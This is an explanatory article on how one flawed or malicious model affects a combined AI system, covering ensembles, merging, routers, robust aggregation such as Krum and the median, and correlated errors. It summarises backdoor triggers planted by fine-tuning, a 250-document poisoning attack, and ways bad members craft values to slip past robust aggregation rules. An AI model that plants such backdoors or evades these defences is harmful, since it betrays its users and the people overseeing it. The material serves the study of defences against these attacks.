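# Weakest-link and averaging effects when AI models are combined

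## What does "as safe as its weakest part" mean for combined models?

Many AI products run on more than one model. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes and abilities behind one chat window (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can hand part of a job to a second, cheaper model. Researchers also have several models vote on an answer, or average the numbers inside them to make one new model. If one of these models is unsafe, how unsafe is the combined system?

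"As safe as its weakest part" is commonly taken to mean that the weakest model determines the safety of the whole system, but this does not hold for every way of combining models. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex and concluded that the weakest agent in a system defines the system's safety. *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) added one malicious model to five good ones, and the system's mean score over ten tests did not fall when it averaged the six models' predictions.

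### Models, agents and backdoors

A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that set the strength of the connections inside its network. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on additional data to adapt it to a task or a manner of answering. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a file system, to pursue a goal over many steps.

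A refusal is when a model declines a request, such as one for help building a weapon. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The unsafe rate is the share of its outputs that are unsafe on a stated set of inputs, so a lower rate means a safer model. But a model that refused everything would have an unsafe rate of zero and be useless, so a low rate means little without a measure of how well the model does its work.

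A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In a small example from Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a model learns to name Lima as the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito. An attacker then adds training examples that open with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and whose target response agrees with the user, right or wrong. After training, the model still answers Lima to ordinary users but answers Quito to a user who types the phrase and suggests Quito. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the behaviour they want. For a working backdoor of this kind it is close to 100%, while accuracy on ordinary questions is unchanged, at about 88% in Khilar's models.

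Here, a member is any model, expert or agent in a combined system. A flawed member gives wrong or unsafe outputs more often than the others, on all inputs or only on some. The combining rule is the procedure that produces one output from several members.

### Four ways of combining models

The most familiar way is to pool answers. Every member works on the same input, and a rule such as a majority vote turns their outputs into one. Pooling can also happen at each token. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, write the pooled probability of the next token as

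p = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₙpₙ

where pᵢ is the probability that member i assigns and the λs are fixed shares, none negative, that add up to one. With five equal members each share is a fifth. The price is that all the members have to run on every input. They also need the same vocabulary of tokens, as Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo*, point out.

Merging applies the same formula to the weights: w = λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + … + λₙwₙ. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than one member, and the members no longer exist as separate parts. Merging generally requires members of the same architecture. It also assumes that models fine-tuned from a common ancestor have weights close enough together that the points between them are good models too. Lotfi and colleagues note that this assumption may fail when the members have learned very different tasks. Because a network's behaviour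 is not a linear function of its weights, averaging the weights of a safe and an unsafe model need not give a model whose unsafe rate is the average of theirs.

A router sets how much each member contributes to the response to each request, and in the extreme case one member produces the whole response. Some routers choose between whole models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router is part of a single network and picks a few of its sub-networks for each token.

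Members can also exchange messages, so that one model's output becomes part of another's input. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) includes in this category debates, feedback on drafts and division of labour, in which an orchestrator splits up the task and sub-agents carry out the parts and report back. Exchanging messages, unlike the other methods, lets a flawed member change what the sound members produce, and the paper lists the spread of errors from one model to the next among the method's known difficulties.

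The method that works best when all the members are good can lose the most when one is malicious. Lotfi and colleagues combined ten fine-tuned versions of a small language model and tested them on 256 tasks. Routing made the best predictions, followed by pooling and then merging. Yang and colleagues found almost the opposite order when the group included a malicious member. Their two routers lost up to 22% and 35% of their average score. Two methods based on exchanged messages lost at most 5% and 7%, one merging method lost at most 8%, and averaging the predictions for each token lost nothing. Yang and colleagues attributed this last result to the small share that each member has in an average, whereas a router can send a request to the malicious member alone. All of these models were small (the good members in the main tests were fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024),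 so the ordering is probably a better guide than the exact percentages.

### Three yardsticks

Someone might test five models on a fixed set of inputs and find that four of them each give an unsafe output on 1% of the inputs and the fifth on 50%. They then combine the five models and test the combined system on the same inputs.

If the system's unsafe rate is near 50%, the rate of its least safe member, the system follows the weakest-link pattern. A rate near the mean of the five members' rates, (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 50) / 5 = 10.8%, indicates the averaging pattern, and a rate near 1% indicates the safest-member pattern.

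These yardsticks describe a result without specifying how the models are combined to produce it. A router that picks one of the five at random has a rate of 10.8%, whereas a majority vote has a far lower rate if the members err independently. The system's rate can also fall outside the range of the yardsticks, since members that influence one another could push it above 50% and members that correct one another could push it below 1%.

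Averaging gives a lower risk than the weakest-link pattern, but the risk can still be high. A system at 10.8% is more than ten times as risky as any of its four good members used alone. Under averaging, adding more good members dilutes the effect of a bad one. With ninety-nine members at 1% and one at 50%, the mean falls to about 1.5%, while the weakest-link figure stays at 50%.

Writers on the subject often say that a system's safety equals the minimum safety of its parts. Minimum safety means maximum risk. The five models give safe outputs on 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% and 50% of the inputs, so the minimum is 50%, from the model with the highest unsafe rate. Taking the minimum of the unsafe rates instead would give 1%, which would make the system as safe as its safest parts.

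| Pattern | In terms of unsafe rates | In terms of safety | Five-model example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | highest rate | minimum safety | 50% unsafe |
| Averaging | mean rate | mean safety | 10.8% unsafe |
| Safest-member | lowest rate | maximum safety | 1% unsafe |

### Hirshleifer's dykes

The three rules come from economics. A public good is something a whole community shares, such as flood protection, and economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. Under a weakest-link rule the community gets the smallest individual contribution, and under a best-shot rule it gets the largest. His main illustration was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke and the sea comes in over the lowest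 stretch.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the distinction to the reliability and security of computer systems, using city walls as the example instead of dykes. A city's defence may depend on the total work the builders put into one wall, or on the wall's height at its lowest point. If there are several walls, the defence may depend only on the highest.

Varian found that systems become more reliable with more contributors if efforts add up, and less reliable if reliability depends on the weakest link. As models from the same pool are added to a group, the highest unsafe rate can only rise or stay the same, and the lowest can only fall or stay the same. The mean does not tend to move in either direction, because averaging divides the sum by the number of members. Averaging therefore lacks the gain from added members that Varian found under summation.

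Much of the economic theory is about incentives and does not apply here, because a fine-tuned model does not choose how safe to be in response to the other models. For example, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, argued that people should free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under best-shot, and their experiments confirmed it. The arithmetic does carry over, including a useful refinement from Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*. He ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each rank its own weight. Putting all the weight on the smallest gives the weakest-link rule and equal weights give summation, with a range of rules in between. Real systems may fall in that range and match none of the three yardsticks. For instance, if the worst of the five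 models had half the weight and the other four shared the rest, the system would stand at 25.5%.

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, criticised the dyke example by observing that an islander can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. The neighbour's low dyke then no longer matters to them. The objection also holds for AI systems. A weak member determines how safe the whole system is only if nothing stands between its failure and the final output. A filter or a second reader may stop that failure, as the inland dyke stops water from the neighbour's land.

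"Veto" has opposite implications in the economics of weakest links and in combined AI systems. Hirshleifer described the weakest-link case as one in which each individual has a veto on the total, meaning the total amount of protection. An AI system in which each member can veto the answer tends towards the safest-member pattern, because the most cautious member determines the answer.

### Which flaw, and on which inputs?

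Two models with the same unsafe rate of 50% can fail in very different ways. One might fail at random on half of its attempts at any question, while another might fail every time on half of the topics and never on the rest. Whether the other models in the combination can make up for the flaw depends on how the unsafe model fails, but discussions of the weakest link often don't distinguish between these cases.

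The effect of a flaw depends partly on whether it is accidental or deliberate. Accidental errors tend to differ between members, so when one is wrong the others are often right, though less often if they all derive from the same model and share its blind spots. An attacker can make the errors coincide. When Yang and colleagues put several malicious members into a system and varied how much their behaviour differed, the more uniform groups did more damage. An attacker also doesn't need much access to plant a flaw. Davies and Gal (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant a backdoor. The number was the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on over twenty times as much data.

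A flaw may show on all inputs or only on rare ones. Suppose the fifth model is unsafe on 1% of ordinary inputs, like the others, but has a backdoor that works every time, and the trigger has no effect on the other four. On ordinary inputs all three yardsticks are 1%, so no test on such inputs could tell the patterns apart. On inputs that contain the trigger, they are 100%, 20.8% and 1%. The same system can be unsafe on 1% of inputs in one test and on all of them in another, so an unsafe rate needs a stated set of inputs.

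The risk also depends on who chooses the inputs. If the trigger turns up by chance in one request in a million, even a system that passes the backdoor on in full has an average unsafe rate only about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point higher than before. An attacker who knows the phrase gets the unsafe output every time. Bengio and colleagues distinguish safety, the property of being unlikely to cause harm, from robustness, which is safe behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. Even without a backdoor, an attacker can raise the chance of an unsafe output by repeating a request. If a system has an unsafe rate of 10.8% and each attempt has an independent chance of failure, ten attempts produce at least one unsafe output with a probability of about 68%.

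The term "worst case" needs checking wherever it appears. Yang and colleagues made their malicious models in four ways: prompting, altering the model's internal activity, fine-tuning on bad answers, and training with a reversed reward. The routers lost an average of 13.8% of their score across the four methods. The 35% loss is the average over all test questions for the more fragile router under the most damaging method. None of the methods planted a trigger, so neither figure measures how these systems would perform against a backdoor.

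## How far can one bad member move the result?

Suppose five models estimate the same quantity and answer 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The mean is 10, and so is the median, the middle value when the answers are sorted. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, is also 10. If the model that answered 11 fails and answers 1,000 instead, the mean rises to 207.8, while the median stays at 10 and the trimmed mean rises only to 10.3. If a second model also answers 1,000, the trimmed mean rises to about 340, but the median is still at most 12. A third answer of 1,000 moves the median to 1,000.

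| Answers | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8, 9, 10, 12, 1,000 | 207.8 | 10.3 | 10 |
| 8, 9, 10, 1,000, 1,000 | 405.4 | 339.7 | 10 |
| 8, 9, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 603.4 | 669.7 | 1,000 |

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of the values that can move the result arbitrarily far. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) gives it as 1/n for the mean of n values and about one half for the median. A trimmed mean that drops t values from each end breaks down once t + 1 values are bad, so its breakdown point is (t + 1)/n, a formula found in *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth*. For the five models in the table, the breakdown point is one fifth for the mean, two fifths for the trimmed mean and three fifths for the median. Some texts, such as *Investigation of finite-sample properties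 of robust location and scale estimators* (2019), instead use the largest share that a rule tolerates, which gives zero, one fifth and two fifths for the same three rules.

A rule that ignored its members and always answered 10 would never break down. To exclude such cases, *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), which traces the idea to a 1968 thesis by the statistician Frank Hampel, compares only rules that shift along with their data: adding 7 to every answer has to add 7 to the result. Among these rules one half is the best possible breakdown point, and the median reaches it. (Three fifths is above one half only because five members don't divide evenly.)

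The median can still move. If the model that answered 8 had failed instead, the median would have risen to 11. But while fewer than half of the members are bad, the median can't leave the range of the good answers, however extreme the bad ones are. Jiang (2026) gives a short proof in *Median Temporal Ensembling*. Suppose q of M values are bad, with 2q < M. In the sorted list, the median then lies between positions q + 1 and M − q, inclusive. At least one of the q + 1 smallest values is good, so the value at position q + 1, and therefore the median, is no smaller than the smallest good value. By the same argument from the top of the list, the median is no larger than the largest good value.

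Jiang checked the result on a simulated robot arm. Its controller makes a new plan every few steps, so seven or eight overlapping plans usually cover each movement, and the standard software takes their weighted mean. Jiang corrupted the camera images behind some of the plans. In the 53,704 time steps where some but fewer than half of the plans were corrupt, the median never left the range of the clean plans, while the mean left it 81–93% of the time. In a task of moving a can into a bin, with three of every seven images under attack, switching from the mean to the median raised the success rate from 33.5% to 67.5%.

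Switching to the median made no difference against a simulated printed patch in the scene. The patch shifted all the plans by nearly the same amount, and a median cannot remove an error that all the members share. Success was 19% under both rules.

The median also loses information even when no member is bad, because it ignores how far the other answers are from it. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the plain average of language models' forecasts captured more of the useful signal than the median did.

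### Why no weighted average withstands an arbitrary member

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single member can move a mean to any point. They studied the training of one model on many computers. Each computer, or worker, uses its own share of the data to propose a change to the model's weights, and a server combines the proposals, usually by averaging them. Some workers may be Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for parts of a system that can behave in any way. In the proof, Byzantine workers can see the other workers' proposals and act together.

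Write the combined result as

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where Vᵢ is the proposal of worker i and none of the λs is zero. Let U be any target. If worker n is the bad one, it sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − λ₂V₂ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Putting this into the first formula cancels all the other proposals and leaves F = U, which completes the proof.

In the example, the four sound models answered 8, 9, 10 and 12, which add up to 39. A fifth model that sends 5 × 50 − 39 = 211 makes the mean exactly 50. Giving the bad member a smaller weight doesn't help, because it can send a larger number to compensate. A weight of zero would help, but as Blanchard and colleagues note, the server would first need to identify the bad worker. Hitting an exact target requires the other values, but any huge number will ruin the result.

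### Krum

Since no weighted average works, Blanchard and colleagues looked for a rule that selects one of the proposals. Selecting the proposal with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others works with one bad member but not with two. Suppose that three good members answer 8, 9 and 10, one bad member sends 1,000 and a second sends 256.75. The 1,000 moves the mean of all five answers far from the good ones, and the second bad member's answer equals that mean. The rule selects 256.75 because the sum of squared distances is always smallest at the mean.

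Their solution, Krum, leaves remote values out of the sum. Suppose that at most f of the n members are bad. For each member, Krum finds the n − f − 2 other members with the nearest values and adds up the squared distances to them. It then outputs the value of the member with the lowest total. If the answers are 8, 9, 10, 12 and 1,000 and f = 1, Krum uses each member's two nearest neighbours. The totals, in the same order, are 5, 2, 5, 13 and almost two million, so Krum outputs 9.

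The guarantee requires that n exceed 2f + 2. The proof works only if at least one of a member's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours is good, and as many as f of them could be bad, so n − 2f − 2 must be at least one. It therefore takes five members to withstand one bad one, seven to withstand two and nine to withstand three. With five members and f = 2, only the nearest neighbour counts. Two bad members that both send 1,000 are at distance zero from each other, so Krum outputs 1,000.

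This condition turned out to be stricter than necessary. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) analysed a version of the score that counts one more neighbour and proved it robust whenever n exceeds 2f. This version outputs 9 in the last example. They also gave the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring proposals. Practitioners generally prefer MultiKrum because it works better in experiments.

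Bareilles and colleagues also give a lower bound on the worst-case error of any rule. They divide the squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of the good members by the variance of the good members (their average squared distance from their own mean). In the worst case, this ratio is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule, where f of the n members are bad. With five members, that is 1/3 if one is bad and 2 if two are. The error a robust rule can guarantee therefore depends on how much the good members disagree, and an attacker can pass as a good member by differing from the others no more than good members do.

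### Bad values close to the good ones

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many weights, within the normal variation between workers, defeated Krum and the trimmed mean and could also plant a backdoor.

The damage can be large even when the result stays near the good values, because the direction of a training step matters as well as its size. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, illustrate this with single numbers. Three good workers propose −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two bad ones propose −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is one of the good values, as guaranteed, but has the opposite sign from the good workers' mean, so the model steps in the wrong direction.

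An attacker can move the median with bad values of any size, as long as they are all on the wrong side. Krum would discard very large values, so the attack on Krum uses values close to the good ones. In Xie and colleagues' second example, six good workers propose values from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three bad workers all propose −0.1. Three bad workers out of nine satisfies Krum's condition. Krum still selects −0.1, because the nearest neighbours of each bad value are the two identical bad values and the good values 0 and 0.02, which are close to it. Both attacks also worked on a real image classifier with 25 workers, of which 12 were bad in the median test and 11 in the Krum test.

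It takes fewer bad workers to spoil the result when the good ones have very different data. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a model to read handwritten digits with 17 workers, 4 of them bad, and gave each worker a very uneven mix of digits. The model reached 98% accuracy without an attack. Under the most damaging of five attacks, accuracy fell to 10% with Krum (no better than guessing), 19% with the median and 27% with the trimmed mean. Replacing each proposal with the average of its nearest neighbours before applying the same rules raised these worst results to 70%, 75% and 79%, respectively. This averaging reduces the disagreement among the good workers, which makes bad proposals harder to hide.

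These experiments all concern training, where a small push in the wrong direction is repeated over hundreds of steps. But when models pool their answers to a single question, a combined answer that stays within the range of the good answers is often good enough.

### When a mean does dilute a flaw

Blanchard and colleagues proved that one member can move an average anywhere, but Yang and colleagues found that averaging six models' predictions for each token cancelled the effect of a malicious one. The results are compatible because the proof applies when a member can send any number, such as 211 or a million. When all values must lie between a and b, a member with weight λ can move a weighted mean by at most λ(b − a). If the five models had been limited to answers between 0 and 20, one model could have moved the mean by at most 4.

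A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one of five equal members can move an averaged probability by at most 20 percentage points, and one of six, as in Yang and colleagues' test, by at most about 17. Votes are limited in the same way because each member has one. A model's weights, proposed changes to them, and the raw scores that some models give to answers have no natural limits. Averaging limits a flawed member's effect on these values only if the designers cap them or the member happens to stay within a normal range.

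When values are capped, changing one member can move the median further than the mean. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) considers replacing one good member with another when one member is bad and all values have a size of at most C. The output of Krum or of the median can move by 2C, the whole width of the permitted range, while a mean of n members can move by at most 2C/n. The median resists extreme values well, but a small change can move it a long way when the good members are evenly split. Suppose five models classify a request as harmful (1) or not (0), and their outputs are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. If one output changes from 0 to 1, the median jumps from 0 to 1 while the mean rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

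A shift of 20 points can also be decisive. Suppose four good models each assign a probability of 55% to a refusal and 45% to a harmful answer, while the flawed model assigns 100% to the harmful answer. The averages are 44% for the refusal and 56% for the harmful answer, so software that always picks the more likely option now picks the harmful one every time.

The effect is different when software samples at random from the averaged probabilities. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this kind of averaging as a random dictatorship, since it is equivalent to picking one member at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and following that member alone. For a single choice, this dilutes a member's flaw exactly in proportion to its weight. But a language model makes a new choice at every token. With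 five equally weighted members, one of them flawed, the chance that at least one of ten tokens comes from the flawed member is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The dilution for one token therefore doesn't carry over to a whole answer, although the good members may well steer the text back afterwards.

### Multiplying probabilities instead of adding them

Members' probabilities can also be multiplied. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and the pooled probability of an option is

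p = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) / Z

where Z is the sum of the geometric means over all the options, so that the results add up to one. The technical names are linear pooling for the arithmetic mean and logarithmic pooling for the geometric one. Adding up models' raw scores before the software turns them into probabilities is also logarithmic pooling, as Lee and colleagues point out.

When the members disagree only moderately, the choice between arithmetic and geometric averaging hardly matters. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The arithmetic mean is 50%, and the geometric mean after rescaling is 49%.

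Linear and logarithmic pooling give different results when someone is nearly certain that an option is wrong. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives almost no probability to the bed they checked and splits the rest equally between the other two. Together they have good reason to think the monster is under the third bed, but linear pooling gives that bed only 49.98%, while logarithmic pooling gives it 94.6%.

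If one member gives an option a probability of exactly zero, the product is zero whatever probabilities the others assign, so a single zero acts as a veto. Suppose four models give a harmful continuation 60% and a fifth gives it zero. The arithmetic mean is 48% and the geometric mean is zero. Language models as normally built never assign exactly zero, and the veto weakens quickly as the fifth model's probability rises. If there is only one alternative continuation and the fifth model gives the harmful one a probability of one in ten billion, the pooled probability of the harmful one is about 1.4%. At one in a thousand, it is 26%.

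A flawed member can also veto an option by giving it zero probability. If four good models give a refusal 99% and the flawed one gives it zero, the geometric mean rules out the refusal, while the arithmetic mean leaves it at 79%. If every option gets zero from at least one member, the normalizing constant Z is zero and the formula gives no answer. Consensus sampling is better suited to this case because it has abstention built in.

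Blanchard and colleagues' proof explains why one member can move this rule's result so far. Logarithmic pooling takes a geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, and the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. A member that could report any probabilities could therefore move the pooled ones to any set of non-zero values. Linear pooling averages the probabilities themselves, so it keeps the 20-point limit.

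In forecasting, where the members are usually honest, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling. If a member may be malicious, linear pooling is the safer default, unless the benefit of letting one member veto harmful outputs outweighs the risk that a member vetoes safe ones.

### One family from minimum to maximum

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to a larger family. The generalised mean of order r of n positive numbers is

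Mᵣ = ((a₁ʳ + a₂ʳ + … + aₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

The power mean with exponent r is the arithmetic mean when r = 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0. It approaches the smallest number as r falls towards minus infinity and the largest as r grows towards infinity. Raising r never lowers the result.

Applied to the unsafe rates of four models at 1% and one at 50%, the formula puts the three yardsticks on one scale:

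| Order r | Name | Result | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | minimum | 1% | safest-member |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 1.2% | |
| 0 | geometric mean | 2.2% | |
| 1 | arithmetic mean | 10.8% | averaging |
| 2 | quadratic mean | 22.4% | |
| +∞ | maximum | 50% | weakest-link |

This scale describes systems, and a system at 22% need not compute a quadratic mean. But a system can also use the same formula to combine its members' probabilities, if it rescales the results to add up to one. In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) scored predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. They proved that for r from 0 to 1, the pooled prediction always scores at least as well as the members do on average. Orders below 0 can score below that average where the members strongly disagree, and orders above 1 can do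 so where they agree. In their tests on image and text classifiers, the best order was close to the range from 0 to 1.

That is a good argument for the two familiar means in ordinary use, but the guarantee offers little protection against a flawed member because it compares the pool only with the average member. One member that gives the truth a probability near zero can make the average score arbitrarily bad.

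### Series, parallel and k-of-n systems

So far the members have supplied numbers or probabilities. But we often need to know only whether each member fails on a given input and how many failures make the whole system fail. Reliability engineers have standard formulas for this, but the formulas assume that members fail independently, which models with a common ancestor often don't. Let pᵢ be the probability that member i fails.

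In a series system, any one failure is enough:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In a parallel system, all the members must fail:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Between the two are k-of-n systems, which fail if at least k of the n members do. If all members have the same failure probability p, then

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. (Engineers often let k stand for the number of members that must work, so it is worth checking which one a text means.) With k = 1 the formula gives the series system and with k = n the parallel one.

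The five models don't all have the same probability, but the calculation for a majority vote is still short. The vote fails if three or more members do. Half of the time the flawed member fails, and then two or more of the four good ones must fail too, which has a probability of 0.0592%. The other half of the time three or more good ones must fail, at 0.0004%. The average of the two is about 0.03%. The other values of k work in the same way:

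| Failures needed | System's unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| any 1 of 5 (series) | 52% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.0% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 0.03% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0002% |
| all 5 (parallel) | 5 in a billion |

A system that picks one of the five models at random for each input has an unsafe rate of 10.8%, which is between the rates in the first two rows. The same five models can therefore make a system that fails on half of its inputs or one that almost never fails.

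The majority vote fails about 34 times less often than one good model used alone. With five good models, a majority would fail on only 0.001% of inputs, so the flawed member makes the vote about 30 times more likely to fail. A member that fails half of the time works like a coin toss that breaks ties among the other four, which makes the vote exactly as reliable as one among three good models.

The systems at the two ends of the table have rates outside the range of their members' rates. The series system, at 52%, is slightly worse than its worst member, and adding good members makes it worse still. With ninety-nine models at 1% and one at 50%, its rate is about 82%. The parallel system is far safer than its safest member.

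A system can be in series for one kind of failure and in parallel for another. Suppose any one of the five models can block an answer. The system is parallel for unsafe answers, because one gets through only if all five models fail to block it. It is in series for harmless requests, because a single mistaken refusal blocks the answer. If each model independently refuses 2% of harmless requests, the system refuses 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, of them.

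## Does voting over answers outweigh a flawed model?

The 0.03% failure rate for a majority vote among the five example models holds only if the models fail independently. The value of a vote among real models depends largely on how often they make the same mistake.

An ensemble is a group of models that together produce one prediction. Mattei, in *Ensembles in machine learning*, dates the popularity of ensembles in the field to the 1990s, but the mathematical argument for them is two centuries older. An ensemble can use a majority vote or a looser plurality rule, under which the most common answer wins even if fewer than half of the members give it. Both rules work only with answers that a program can compare, such as yes or no, a number, or a choice from a list.

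### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a jury that has to choose between two options, one of them correct. Each juror is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. If p is below one half, a larger jury does worse, and the best jury is a single person. (The number of jurors has to be odd, because ties spoil the pattern.)

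Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are, with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, or if exactly two are, with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The total is 78.4%. The k-of-n formula gives the results for larger groups:

| Voters | All independent | One always wrong | All miss the same 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 49.0% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 65.2% | 78.7% |
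| 11 | 92.2% | 85.0% | 79.9% |

A voter who is always wrong turns every tie among the others into a wrong verdict. In a group of three, the other two must both be right, so the vote is less accurate than one good voter alone, who is right 70% of the time. A group of five with one such voter is still below 70%, while a group of seven reaches 74.4%. The vote still does better than the averaging pattern, since the members' mean accuracy is only 46.7% in the group of three and 63.6% in a group of eleven.

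In a very large group, the vote is right as long as the good members' correct votes make up more than half of the total. If good members are right 70% of the time, they must make up more than 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, of the group. The vote can then withstand up to about 29% of members who are always wrong. It can withstand almost half, which is the breakdown point of the median, only if the good members are always right. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the corresponding guarantee for models under attack. If more than half of an odd number of models still give the right verdict, the vote is right whatever the rest do.

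The last column of the table shows the effect of dependence. All voters miss the same 20% of questions and are independently right on 87.5% of the others, so each voter's accuracy is still 70%. The vote's accuracy can't exceed 80%, however many voters are added. Going from three voters to eleven adds about 3 percentage points, compared with 14 when the voters are independent.

Dependence between voters' errors can also help. If three voters are each wrong on 30% of the questions but never on the same ones, the majority vote is always right. If exactly two voters are wrong whenever any of them is, the vote is right only 55% of the time. We can't predict where in this range the vote will fall from the voters' individual accuracy alone.

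### Independently written programs

Software engineers tried using voting to guard against programming errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output is used. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more.

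Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Programmers who worked separately still shared some misconceptions. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms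 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that voting may still help, but by less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

AI coding agents have since produced a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the 1986 specification and obtained 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. The excess looks smaller than in 1986 mainly because one very bad program raises the expected number. Among just the 13 Pascal programs, at least two failed together on 419 tests, when about 3 were expected.

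Ron and colleagues then had every possible group of three programs vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program had failed 10,469 times on its own, but no group that contained it failed more than 419 times, so voting removed nearly all the errors peculiar to that program. Almost a third of the groups still failed, about 416 times each on average, because at least two members shared a mistake. The most common was calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them, which can be different. Using different agents or languages often did not prevent shared mistakes.

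### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

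Some of this agreement on wrong answers may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. The reason hardly matters for a vote, because identical wrong answers can form a majority and scattered ones rarely do.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors than other models did. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they had different makers and architectures. A vote among better models therefore starts from higher accuracy but probably removes a smaller share of their mistakes.

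### The ceiling on voting and routing

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, derived and measured a limit on the accuracy of any system that always returns one member's answer, such as a router or a vote. Let β be the share of questions that all members get wrong. The system also gets these questions wrong, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β.

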